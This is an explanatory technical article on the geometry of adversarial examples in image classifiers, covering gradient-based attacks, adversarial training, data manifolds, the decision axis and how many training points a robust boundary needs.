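# The geometry of adversarial examples: data manifolds and distances to decision boundaries

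## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and data manifolds

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier labels it differently. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, then one of the best image-recognition networks, had labelled correctly, and adjusted them until it labelled them "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

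Random noise causes far fewer errors than tailored perturbations do. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on a small network for reading handwritten digits. The network misread every training image after tailored perturbations that averaged 0.065 per pixel. It misread only 4.3% of the images after Gaussian noise (an independent random change to each pixel) of size 0.3, which is nearly five times as large. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size. This is why so much work on the subject is geometric, treating each image as a point in a space and a classifier as a division of that space into regions with different labels.

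### Classifiers, boundaries and norms

A digital image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so it is a point in the d-dimensional space ℝᵈ. The research often uses three datasets. MNIST contains grey-scale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d = 3,072. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, which networks usually receive as 224 × 224 colour images, so d = 150,528.

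A classifier for K classes is a function g from ℝᵈ to ℝᴷ that gives an image x one score per class, g₁(x) to g_K(x). The predicted label f(x) is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, so the two highest scores tie there. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is a flat surface of dimension d − 1. A deep network's boundary can bend. For most networks in practical use, nobody can write down a formula for the regions it separates (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*), so researchers have to probe the boundary point by point.

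A perturbation is a vector r added to x, and its size depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + r_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|. A perturbation of size ε has norm at most ε. The usual test on CIFAR-10 uses ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

Small changes to every value add up. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.7. That is still short compared with the distance between random points in the space. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives d/6 as the expected squared distance between two random points in the d-dimensional unit cube, which for CIFAR-10 means a distance of about 23.

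### How attacks find a perturbation

Most attacks use the loss L(x, y), which is high when the classifier gives the correct label y of an image x a low probability. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The attack uses the gradient ∇ₓL to determine which pixel values to increase and which to decrease.

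The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The method moves every value up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (a type of deep network current at the time) misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

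The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. After every step it clips the image, so that no value ends up more than ε from where it began:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) compared the single-step attack with the basic iterative method (BIM) on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The single-step attack halved the accuracy of an Inception network even at the smallest ε they tried. BIM reduced accuracy more for ε up to about 48 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and its finer perturbations left the image intact.

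Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. It projects each step back onto the set of allowed perturbations, whatever the norm, and usually starts from a random point in that set. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times around single images and found that the runs ended at almost the same loss. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, at angles close to 90°. This suggests that a vulnerable image tends to have many separate bad perturbations of similar severity. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much worse ones.

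All three methods fix ε and look for the most harmful perturbation within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the shortest r that produces a chosen wrong label while x + r remains a valid image. They could solve this only approximately, because the loss of a neural network is not convex. The length of any perturbation that changes the label is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, but a failed search doesn't show that the boundary is farther away.

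### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training puts such attacks inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, one chooses the weights θ to minimise the average, over the training data, of the worst loss within the allowed perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of images, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on those perturbed images. The strength of the inner attack matters a great deal, since networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with large ε became robust to FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. Their PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10 correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255.

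A classifier's measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a fixed perturbation size. This is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two versions of PGD that need no hand-tuned step size with two attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients. They ran this combination, AutoAttack, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models.

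AutoAttack has since become the standard test, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by it. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and found that its robust accuracy was 0%. The most robust model in the survey *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at the same ε of 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model. Adversarial training therefore improves robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and even the most robust model misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attack.

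Some of those failures may not be due to the classifier alone. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also misclassified many of the perturbed images that its best network got wrong. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can evidently change what a picture shows, so a norm is not an especially good proxy for what people notice.

### Random directions in high-dimensional space

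Noise has a weak effect largely because a random direction in high-dimensional space is usually almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. Let v be a fixed unit vector, such as the one pointing from an image to the nearest point of the boundary, and let u be a random unit vector, with all directions equally likely. The cosine of the angle between them is u · v. Since u favours no direction, we can rotate the axes so that v lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to u₁, the first coordinate of u. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√d.

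| Dataset | d | Typical cosine (1/√d) | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.036 | 88.0° |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 89.0° |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 89.9° |

On CIFAR-10, a step of length 1 in a random direction moves an image only about 0.018 towards or away from the nearest part of the decision boundary, because nearly all of the step is parallel to it.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise barely protected a maxout network against FGSM examples. The network misclassified 89.4% of them without any defence and 86.2% after training on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

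### Three distances to the boundary

"The distance to the boundary" can mean two things. The nearest boundary distance, r*, is the length of the smallest perturbation in any direction that changes the label. A directional distance is the smallest t > 0 for which f(x + tv) differs from f(x), where x is the input and v is a given direction. Along some directions, the label never changes within the range of valid images.

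One can also choose m orthogonal directions and measure the distance to the nearest boundary when moving only within the m-dimensional subspace they span. This distance is at least r* and at most the directional distance along any direction in the subspace. When m = d, the subspace is the whole input space and the distance equals r*.

For the same image and network, the distance to the decision boundary can differ enormously depending on the direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show two-dimensional slices through the input space around a single image. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is very far away, and a researcher who saw only this slice would think the network was safe. In slices along other directions, the boundary is close to the image, sharply curved in some slices and almost flat in others.

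### Data manifolds

The data, like the classifier, have a geometry. A manifold is a shape that looks flat when one zooms in far enough. A bent wire in a room is a manifold of dimension k = 1, because an ant on it can only move forwards or backwards. The codimension d − k, where d is the dimension of the surrounding space, is the number of independent directions that leave the manifold. The room has d = 3, so the wire has codimension 2, and the directions perpendicular to it at any point, called normal directions, fill a plane. A bent sheet of paper has k = 2 and codimension 1, so only a single line is normal to it at each point.

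The manifold hypothesis holds that real data of a class lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold. Most points of ℝᵈ look like television static, and the images that people recognise as cats vary in comparatively few ways. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of a CIFAR-10 class at about 20 from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours, and at about 10 from the spread of the data along different directions. For ImageNet classes they again found roughly 20, in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The nearest-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the sample is enormous, so the true figure may well be higher. But even if it were several times 20, the codimension for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions, would be close to 3,000.

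Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, build their theory on this model, with one manifold for each class. They define an adversarial example as a point within ε of a class's manifold that the classifier gives a different label. A decision boundary can leave every point of the manifold on the correct side and still pass very close to it. Training images lie on or very near the manifold, so they provide little information about how to label points displaced from it in the normal directions. Random perturbations point almost entirely in those directions because, by the same symmetry argument as before, on average only k/d of their squared length lies along the manifold. For k = 20 on CIFAR-10, this is less than 1%.

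### Pockets or broad regions

Two early accounts of where adversarial examples lie still shape the discussion. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they form low-probability "pockets", too rare for random sampling to hit but present near virtually every input, like the rational numbers among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a classifier that should separate positive from negative numbers but gets every rational number wrong. It is almost never wrong on a random real number, although every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. However, nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule. The paper instead proposes that the boundary tilts towards the data manifold. Other researchers have since tested the pocket idea by mapping the boundary close to inputs.

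Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum w · x of d input values, with weights of average absolute size a. Adding ε · sign(w) to x changes no input value by more than ε, but every change moves the score in the same direction, so the total shift is ε · a · d. With random signs, most of the changes cancel. If all weights have the same size, the typical shift is then only ε · a · √d, which is 1/√d of the worst case because the cosine between a random direction and w is typically about 1/√d. On CIFAR-10, the worst signs therefore shift the score about 55 times as much as random ones.

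On the linear account, errors fill broad, connected regions, and any sufficiently large step with a positive dot product with the gradient will reach one. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image along its FGSM direction, the class scores changed almost linearly and the network kept misclassifying the image over a long, unbroken stretch. The account could also explain why an example made for one network often fools another, since networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights.

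More detailed measurements contradict strict linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its FGSM example usually lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Mądry and colleagues also found that some perturbations are harmful despite having a negative dot product with the gradient, which would be impossible if the function were linear. Neither result supports the view that adversarial examples lie in pockets, however, because a function can bend many times along a line and still increase steadily, and errors can fill a broad region whether or not the function is linear between the input and that region.

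Neither account fully explains why errors lie so close to correctly classified data, and in March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still called the geometric reasons "mysterious". It is also unclear what distances sampled along random directions can reveal about the nearest error. Nobody can search every direction in 3,072 dimensions, and a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one leading to the nearest error.

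## Describing a robust classifier with tools from manifold reconstruction

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell asked where the decision boundary should lie if the data manifolds were known, rather than searching for it direction by direction. They used ideas from manifold reconstruction, a branch of computational geometry that recovers an unknown surface from a set of points on it.

### Recovering a surface from sample points

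A laser scanner returns a list of points on an object, and a reconstruction algorithm connects them into a mesh of triangles. Infinitely many surfaces pass through any finite set of points, so an algorithm can guarantee an accurate mesh only if the points cover the surface densely enough.

In *Surface Reconstruction by Voronoi Filtering*, Amenta and Bern (1999) use a surface's medial axis to specify how dense a sample of the surface must be. The medial axis is essentially the set of points in space that have more than one nearest point on the surface. For a circle in the plane, it is the centre. The distance from a point p on the surface to the medial axis is the local feature size, LFS(p), which is small where the surface bends sharply or where two parts of it come close together. Amenta and Bern require every point p to have a sample point within distance ρ · LFS(p), for some fixed fraction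 ρ, so the sample must be denser where LFS is small.

Amenta and Bern's algorithm starts from the Voronoi cell of each sample point, the region of space closer to it than to any other sample point. Joining the points whose cells touch gives the Delaunay triangulation, which fills the space between the points with tetrahedra. They proved that for ρ ≤ 0.1 some of the tetrahedra's faces form a mesh with the same topology as the true surface. To find these triangles, the algorithm takes each cell's farthest corner on each side of the surface, adds these corners to the sample, triangulates again and keeps only the triangles whose three corners are all original sample points. For ρ ≤ 0.06, every remaining triangle lies in a thin layer around the true surface.

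The proofs rely on the shape of the cells. When the sample is dense, each cell is long, thin and almost perpendicular to the surface, so it extends far above and below its sample point but covers only a small patch of the surface. At ρ = 0.1, any part of a cell that is at least LFS away from its sample point lies within about 13° of the normal direction.

Later work simplified the algorithms and tightened the conditions. The Cocone algorithm of Amenta, Choi, Dey and Leekha also gives the correct topology for dense samples, and *A Fast and Simple Surface Reconstruction Algorithm* reports that it has been implemented successfully. Bjerkevik (2021) proved that ρ = 0.66 is enough for curves in a space of any dimension, and that at 0.72 two different curves can fit the same points. The best known guarantee for surfaces in three dimensions was still 0.06.

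### Why the triangulations had to go

These algorithms don't scale to images. The Delaunay triangulation of n points in d dimensions can contain on the order of n^⌈d/2⌉ simplices, the counterparts of triangles in higher dimensions. This bound is a manageable n² in three dimensions, but n^1,536 for CIFAR-10. Some algorithms avoid the full triangulation by working only in the k directions tangent to the manifold, but they run into "slivers", badly shaped simplices that make neighbouring pieces of the mesh inconsistent. The methods that provably remove slivers need impractically large samples.

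Khoury and Hadfield-Menell could do without the triangulations because a classifier doesn't have to reconstruct the manifold, only put each point on the right side of a boundary. They kept the medial axis, distances to it, tubes around a manifold and long, thin Voronoi cells from the proofs, and adapted these concepts to several classes and to norms other than ℓ2. Their sampling conditions, which the next section covers, depend on the manifold's dimension k and not on the ambient dimension d.

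### The decision axis, the reach and the ε-tube

The data manifold M is the union of the manifolds Mᵢ of the separate classes. A ball is round in the ℓ2 norm and a cube in the ℓ∞ norm. Around almost every point in the input space, a growing ball touches one class before any other. The decision axis Λₚ is the set of points around which a growing ball in the ℓp norm first touches two or more classes at the same time.

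The decision axis is the part of the medial axis that matters for classification. If two circles of radius 1 have centres 10 apart and each circle is a separate class, the medial axis includes both centres, because each centre is equally far from all the points on its circle. The decision axis excludes the centres, because those points all belong to one class, and is just the straight line midway between the circles. For two flat classes, the decision axis would be the maximum-margin boundary of a support vector machine. For curved classes, it can also be curved.

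The reach of a boundary is the smallest distance from any point of the data manifold to that boundary, so it equals the smallest value of r* over the manifold. For the decision axis, the reach is half the smallest distance between two classes. Elsewhere in geometry, "reach" means the distance from a manifold to its own medial axis. The two circles, for example, have a standard reach of 1, the distance from each circle to its centre, but a reach of 4 in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's sense, because the gap between them is 8. A class can therefore curve tightly without making classification harder, as long as the other classes are far away.

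The ε-tube is the set of all points within distance ε of the data manifold. The adversarial examples defined earlier are the points in this tube that the classifier mislabels. The attacker may start from any point of the manifold, whether or not it appears in a dataset.

The manifold is k-dimensional, but the tube is d-dimensional because it contains a d-dimensional ball of radius ε around every point of the manifold. For example, an infinitely thin wire in a room has no volume, but the tube around it is a solid cable whose volume is roughly the wire's length times πε². A classifier can therefore classify every point on the wire correctly but still misclassify most of the cable.

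When ε is below the reach of the decision axis, that axis classifies the whole tube correctly. Let z be a point in the tube of class i, so that some point x of the class lies within ε of it. Any point w of another class is at least twice the reach away from x. By the triangle inequality,

‖w − z‖ ≥ ‖w − x‖ − ‖x − z‖ ≥ 2 · reach − ε > ε

so z is closer to its own class than to any other, and it lies on the correct side. When ε exceeds the reach, the tubes of two classes overlap and every classifier makes errors. If one draws points evenly from the tubes of two classes, the best possible accuracy is 1 minus half the share of the total volume that lies in both tubes. An overlap of 10% caps accuracy at 95%.

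### A cube between two spheres

The decision axis depends on the norm, so the best boundary against ℓ∞ perturbations may be poor against ℓ2 perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved this for two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii R₁ < R₂ and one class on each.

In the ℓ2 norm, the decision axis is the sphere halfway between them, with radius (R₁ + R₂)/2. For the ℓ∞ norm, one needs a cube that touches both spheres without crossing either. Place a cube of half-width Δ on the north pole of the inner sphere, the point (0, …, 0, R₁), so that it rests on the pole like a box on a ball. Its centre is (0, …, 0, R₁ + Δ), and one of its upper corners is (Δ, …, Δ, R₁ + 2Δ). Now enlarge the cube until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The squared length of a corner is then R₂²:

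(d − 1)Δ² + (R₁ + 2Δ)² = R₂²

Expanding gives the quadratic (d + 3)Δ² + 4R₁Δ + R₁² − R₂² = 0, whose positive solution is

Δ = [ −2R₁ + √(R₁² + 3R₂² + d(R₂² − R₁²)) ] / (d + 3)

The centre of the cube is equally far from both spheres in the ℓ∞ norm, so it belongs to Λ∞. But it is directly above the pole, at an ℓ2 distance of only Δ. The square root grows like √d and the denominator like d, so Δ shrinks like 1/√d.

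For radii 1 and 3, the ℓ2 decision axis is a sphere of radius 2, with an ℓ2 reach of 1 in every dimension. The half-width Δ is 0.93 in the plane, 0.26 at d = 100 and 0.05 at d = 3,072. At d = 3,072, an attacker who starts at a pole can therefore cross the ℓ∞ boundary with an ℓ2 step a twentieth as long as the one needed to cross the ℓ2 boundary. This happens because a cube's corners are √d times as far from its centre as its faces are. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also used a provable defence against ℓ∞ perturbations to train networks on such spheres, and the networks' ℓ2 robustness fell as d rose.

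They concluded that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. The example of the spheres doesn't prove this. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 must have at least one entry of size 1/√d or more, so the sphere of radius 2 has an ℓ∞ reach of 1/√d. No boundary can do better, because the two classes are only 2/√d apart in the ℓ∞ norm along the diagonals. The ℓ2 decision axis is therefore optimal in both norms when judged by its weakest point. The theorem does show that a boundary can be optimal for ℓ∞ and still offer very little protection in ℓ2.

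The broader conclusion is still correct, as two points show. If one class is at the origin and the other is at (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), with a hundred entries of 0.1, they are 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm and 11 apart in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Budgets of 0.4 in ℓ∞ and 5 in ℓ1 are each less than half the distance between the classes in that norm, so a decision boundary can withstand either budget alone. But the point (0.4, 0.1, …, 0.1) is within 0.4 of the origin in ℓ∞ and within 0.6 of the other class in ℓ1, so a classifier robust to both kinds of perturbation would have to give it both labels.

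### The dispute over "overfitting"

The theorem was partly a reply to *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). Schott and colleagues had attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and concluded that it "overfits" that norm. They proposed ABS (analysis by synthesis), which learns a separate generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. A variant, Binary ABS, first turns every pixel black or white. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still labelled correctly under the strongest attacks that Schott and colleagues tried.

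| Network | Unaltered images | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell rejected the word "overfits". In their view, the network did what it was trained to do, which was to learn a boundary that is robust in ℓ∞, and such a boundary can lie very close to the data in ℓ2. They pointed out that ABS and Binary ABS are also each strong in one of these two norms and weak in the other.

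Their argument explains the ℓ2 result better than it explains the last column. The theorem compares the best ℓ∞ boundary with the best ℓ2 boundary, and it doesn't explain why training against ℓ∞ perturbations would make a network worse than an ordinary one. Yet an attacker had to change a median of 4 pixels for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 9 for the ordinary network.

Schott and colleagues also complained that the network had not learned what makes a digit a digit. ℓ∞ robustness is unusually easy to achieve on MNIST. Over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Rounding each pixel to black or white therefore removes most ℓ∞ perturbations, and it made an ordinary network about as robust as the one from Mądry and colleagues. In Schott and colleagues' broader tests, however,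 a network with rounded inputs kept 64% accuracy at ε = 0.3, compared with 88% for Mądry and colleagues' network. High ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST is thus weak evidence that a network recognizes digits the way people do.

Part of the disagreement also comes from how robustness was measured. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median ℓ2 distance above 5 for their network. Schott and colleagues lowered the estimate to 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels, not gradients. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, attributed the gap to gradient masking, meaning that training against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST had left the network with gradients that mislead attacks in other norms.

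### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness under one norm can conflict completely with robustness under another. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label y = ±1, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean yη, where η is small, of order 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η can reverse the means of all the weak features but can hardly alter the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature. An input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features lean towards −1 could therefore be a +1 after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 after the ℓ1 attack, and the two are equally likely. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, no better than always giving the same answer.

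Results on real images are less extreme. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on the strongest attack for each image usually made 5–10% more errors than networks trained against a single type of attack. The worst case was MNIST, where a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together reached only 52% accuracy under attacks that use no gradients.

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, compared the main training methods on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. They judged the methods by union accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under attacks in all three norms. The choice of method involved a tradeoff between norms. Picking one type of attack at random for each training step gave 54.0% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks but only 40.7% against ℓ∞. Training on the worst of the three gave 48.6% against ℓ1 and 45.7% against ℓ∞, with a union accuracy of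 44.0%. A method from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which chooses the worst norm anew at every step of the attack, reached nearly the same union accuracy, 43.9%.

Jiang and Singh's own method, RAMP, adds a penalty when the network's predictions under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks differ, and mixes in some ordinary training. It raised union accuracy to 44.6% and reached 46.0% against ℓ∞ attacks alone. A network of the same type trained only against ℓ∞ attacks reached 47.4%, so at these budgets robustness in the other two norms lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by only 1.4 points. The ℓ2 budget was easy to defend against, however, because it is less than a third of the ℓ2 length that an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, union accuracy fell to 37.1%.

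With a much larger network and extra training data, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10. The same network scored 54.7% in its weakest norm, so on nearly every image where it withstood attacks in that norm, it also withstood attacks in the other two. On ImageNet the best union accuracy was 29.1%. *S2O* (2026) has since improved on RAMP for two other sets of budgets by adding a penalty on the statistics of the network's weights.

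Training on attacks outside the ℓp family can also reduce robustness to other attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training on one type of attack changes robustness to others, starting from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which change properties such as hue or orientation, but training on most semantic attacks reduced ℓp robustness.

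### How far apart real classes are

The guarantee for the decision axis assumes that the classes do not touch and that ε is less than half the distance between them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this on four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each training image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The table's last column is half the smallest such distance, which estimates the reach from the sample. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes.

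| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

In every dataset, half the distance exceeds the usual ε, though on SVHN only by a factor of 1.5. To get these figures, Yang and colleagues had to exclude a duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy image from SVHN, and three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger, at 0.220 for CIFAR-10.

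Yang and colleagues then proved that when classes are separated, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest, so its boundary is the decision axis. They noted that these distances change only gradually as the input moves, which makes the classifier a smooth function that a network could in principle learn. They inferred that adversarial training reduces accuracy because of flaws in current training methods, not because the data make the loss unavoidable.

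I would put less weight on the measurements than that inference does.

Two images are at least 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm if one colour value in one pixel differs by 54 steps out of 255, and almost any two different photographs differ by that much somewhere. The test therefore mainly shows that the datasets contain few near-duplicates with conflicting labels. The distance between samples is also only an upper bound on the distance between the manifolds, because adding more images can reduce the distance between samples but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result extends to all images only if the ones they measured are representative.

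Classes can also be separated without each forming a tight group. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes images that are far from every other class but closer to one of those classes than to the rest of their own. A classifier built from only the training images, not the full manifolds, can misclassify such images.

The distances in *OCCAM* (2024) are harder to interpret. They are non-zero between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but they were measured between the internal features of trained networks, where the usual pixel budgets do not apply. In data other than images, classes are not always separated. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), eight of 13 datasets were fully separated, but the two worst kept only 68% and 79% of their points once enough were removed to separate the classes.

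### Uncertain labels and imperfect data

The framework also gives every point of the manifold exactly one correct label. This fails for handwritten digits that could be either a 4 or a 9, where the two manifolds meet and the reach is zero. People's errors on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, mentioned earlier, suggest that photographs have a similar problem. If those perturbed images look like another class, the classes are much closer together than the distance of 0.212 between samples implies, and part of the ε-tube has no correct label to learn.

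Real images also don't lie exactly on a smooth surface. Rounding each colour value to one of 256 levels can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.11 in the ℓ2 norm, and camera noise adds to this. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell allowed for such errors in one of their results, on classifiers that copy the label of the nearest training point. The guarantee still holds if the training points lie up to τ away from the manifold, but the largest gap allowed between training points shrinks by τ.

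## How many training points a robust boundary needs

The decision axis is a robust boundary, but drawing it requires knowing the class manifolds, and a training set contains only a finite number of points from them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore asked how densely the training points must cover the manifolds to guarantee that a learning algorithm labels the whole ε-tube correctly. They proved that an idealised form of adversarial training can need exponentially more points than a nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the simplest methods in machine learning.

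They measured density with a δ-cover, a finite set of training points such that every point of the manifold lies within δ of at least one of them. A smaller δ means a denser set. Unlike the spacing in Amenta and Bern's condition, δ is the same everywhere.

### Two learners

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training point. Every input in a training point's Voronoi cell therefore gets that point's label, and the decision boundary consists of the walls between cells with different labels. As in surface reconstruction, when the training points are dense, their cells are thin and extend far in the directions normal to the data manifold, so the labels reach well into regions without training data.

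The other learner, called the ball learner here, is a theoretical model of adversarial training. It correctly labels every input within a certain distance of a training point and may give any label elsewhere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell set this distance equal to the reach of the decision axis. Two training points from different classes can be as close as twice the reach, so larger balls around them could overlap and require two labels for the same input.

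The guarantees for both learners follow from the triangle inequality. Let z be a point in the tube of class i, and let x be a point of that class's manifold within ε of z. A δ-cover contains a training point s within δ of x, so

‖z − s‖ ≤ ε + δ

Every point of another class is at least 2 · reach − ε away from z, as the previous section showed. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels z correctly, ties aside, if s is closer than that:

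ε + δ ≤ 2 · reach − ε, which gives δ ≤ 2(reach − ε)

The ball learner labels z correctly if z lies inside the ball around s:

ε + δ ≤ reach, which gives δ ≤ reach − ε

The nearest-neighbour classifier can therefore tolerate gaps twice as large. It only needs s to be closer than the training points of other classes, whereas the ball learner needs s to be within a fixed distance. For a reach of 1 and ε = 0.5, a cover with δ = 1 is enough for nearest neighbour, but the ball learner needs δ = 0.5. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the nearest-neighbour boundary approaches the decision axis as the training set becomes denser.

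### Two parallel planes

These conditions are sufficient for any manifold, but a sparser training set is often enough. To show that the gap between the two learners is real, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used an example in which each learner can fail as soon as its training set is sparser than these conditions require. The example has two bounded, parallel k-dimensional planes, one for each class. The planes are 2 apart, so the reach is 1.

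Take a point z at height ε above one plane, on the side that faces the other. The point x directly below it has a training point s within δ, measured along the plane. The lines from x to z and from x to s meet at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem z is at most √(ε² + δ²) from s. The other plane is 2 − ε away from z. Nearest neighbour therefore needs

ε² + δ² ≤ (2 − ε)², which gives δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε)

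and the ball learner needs

ε² + δ² ≤ 1, which gives δ ≤ √(1 − ε²)

Neither limit can be relaxed. If δ exceeds the first limit, a training point on the other plane can be the nearest neighbour of z. If δ exceeds the second, z can lie outside every ball, where the ball learner may mislabel it.

The number of points in a cover of a k-dimensional plane is proportional to 1/δᵏ, so halving δ multiplies the number by 2ᵏ. Because √(1 − ε²) = √(1 − ε) · √(1 + ε), the ball learner needs more training points than nearest neighbour by a factor of

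(2√(1 − ε) / √(1 − ε²))ᵏ = (2/√(1 + ε))ᵏ

Since ε is less than 1, this is always more than 2^(k/2).

| Dimension of the planes, k | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 636 | 135 | 41 |
| 20 | 404,000 | 18,000 | 1,700 |

A dimension of 20 is close to the nearest-neighbour estimates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classes given earlier. The ratios are slightly less certain than they appear in the table, because the proof determines the size of the smallest cover only up to a constant factor. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, therefore restated the result as growth of order 2^(k/2).

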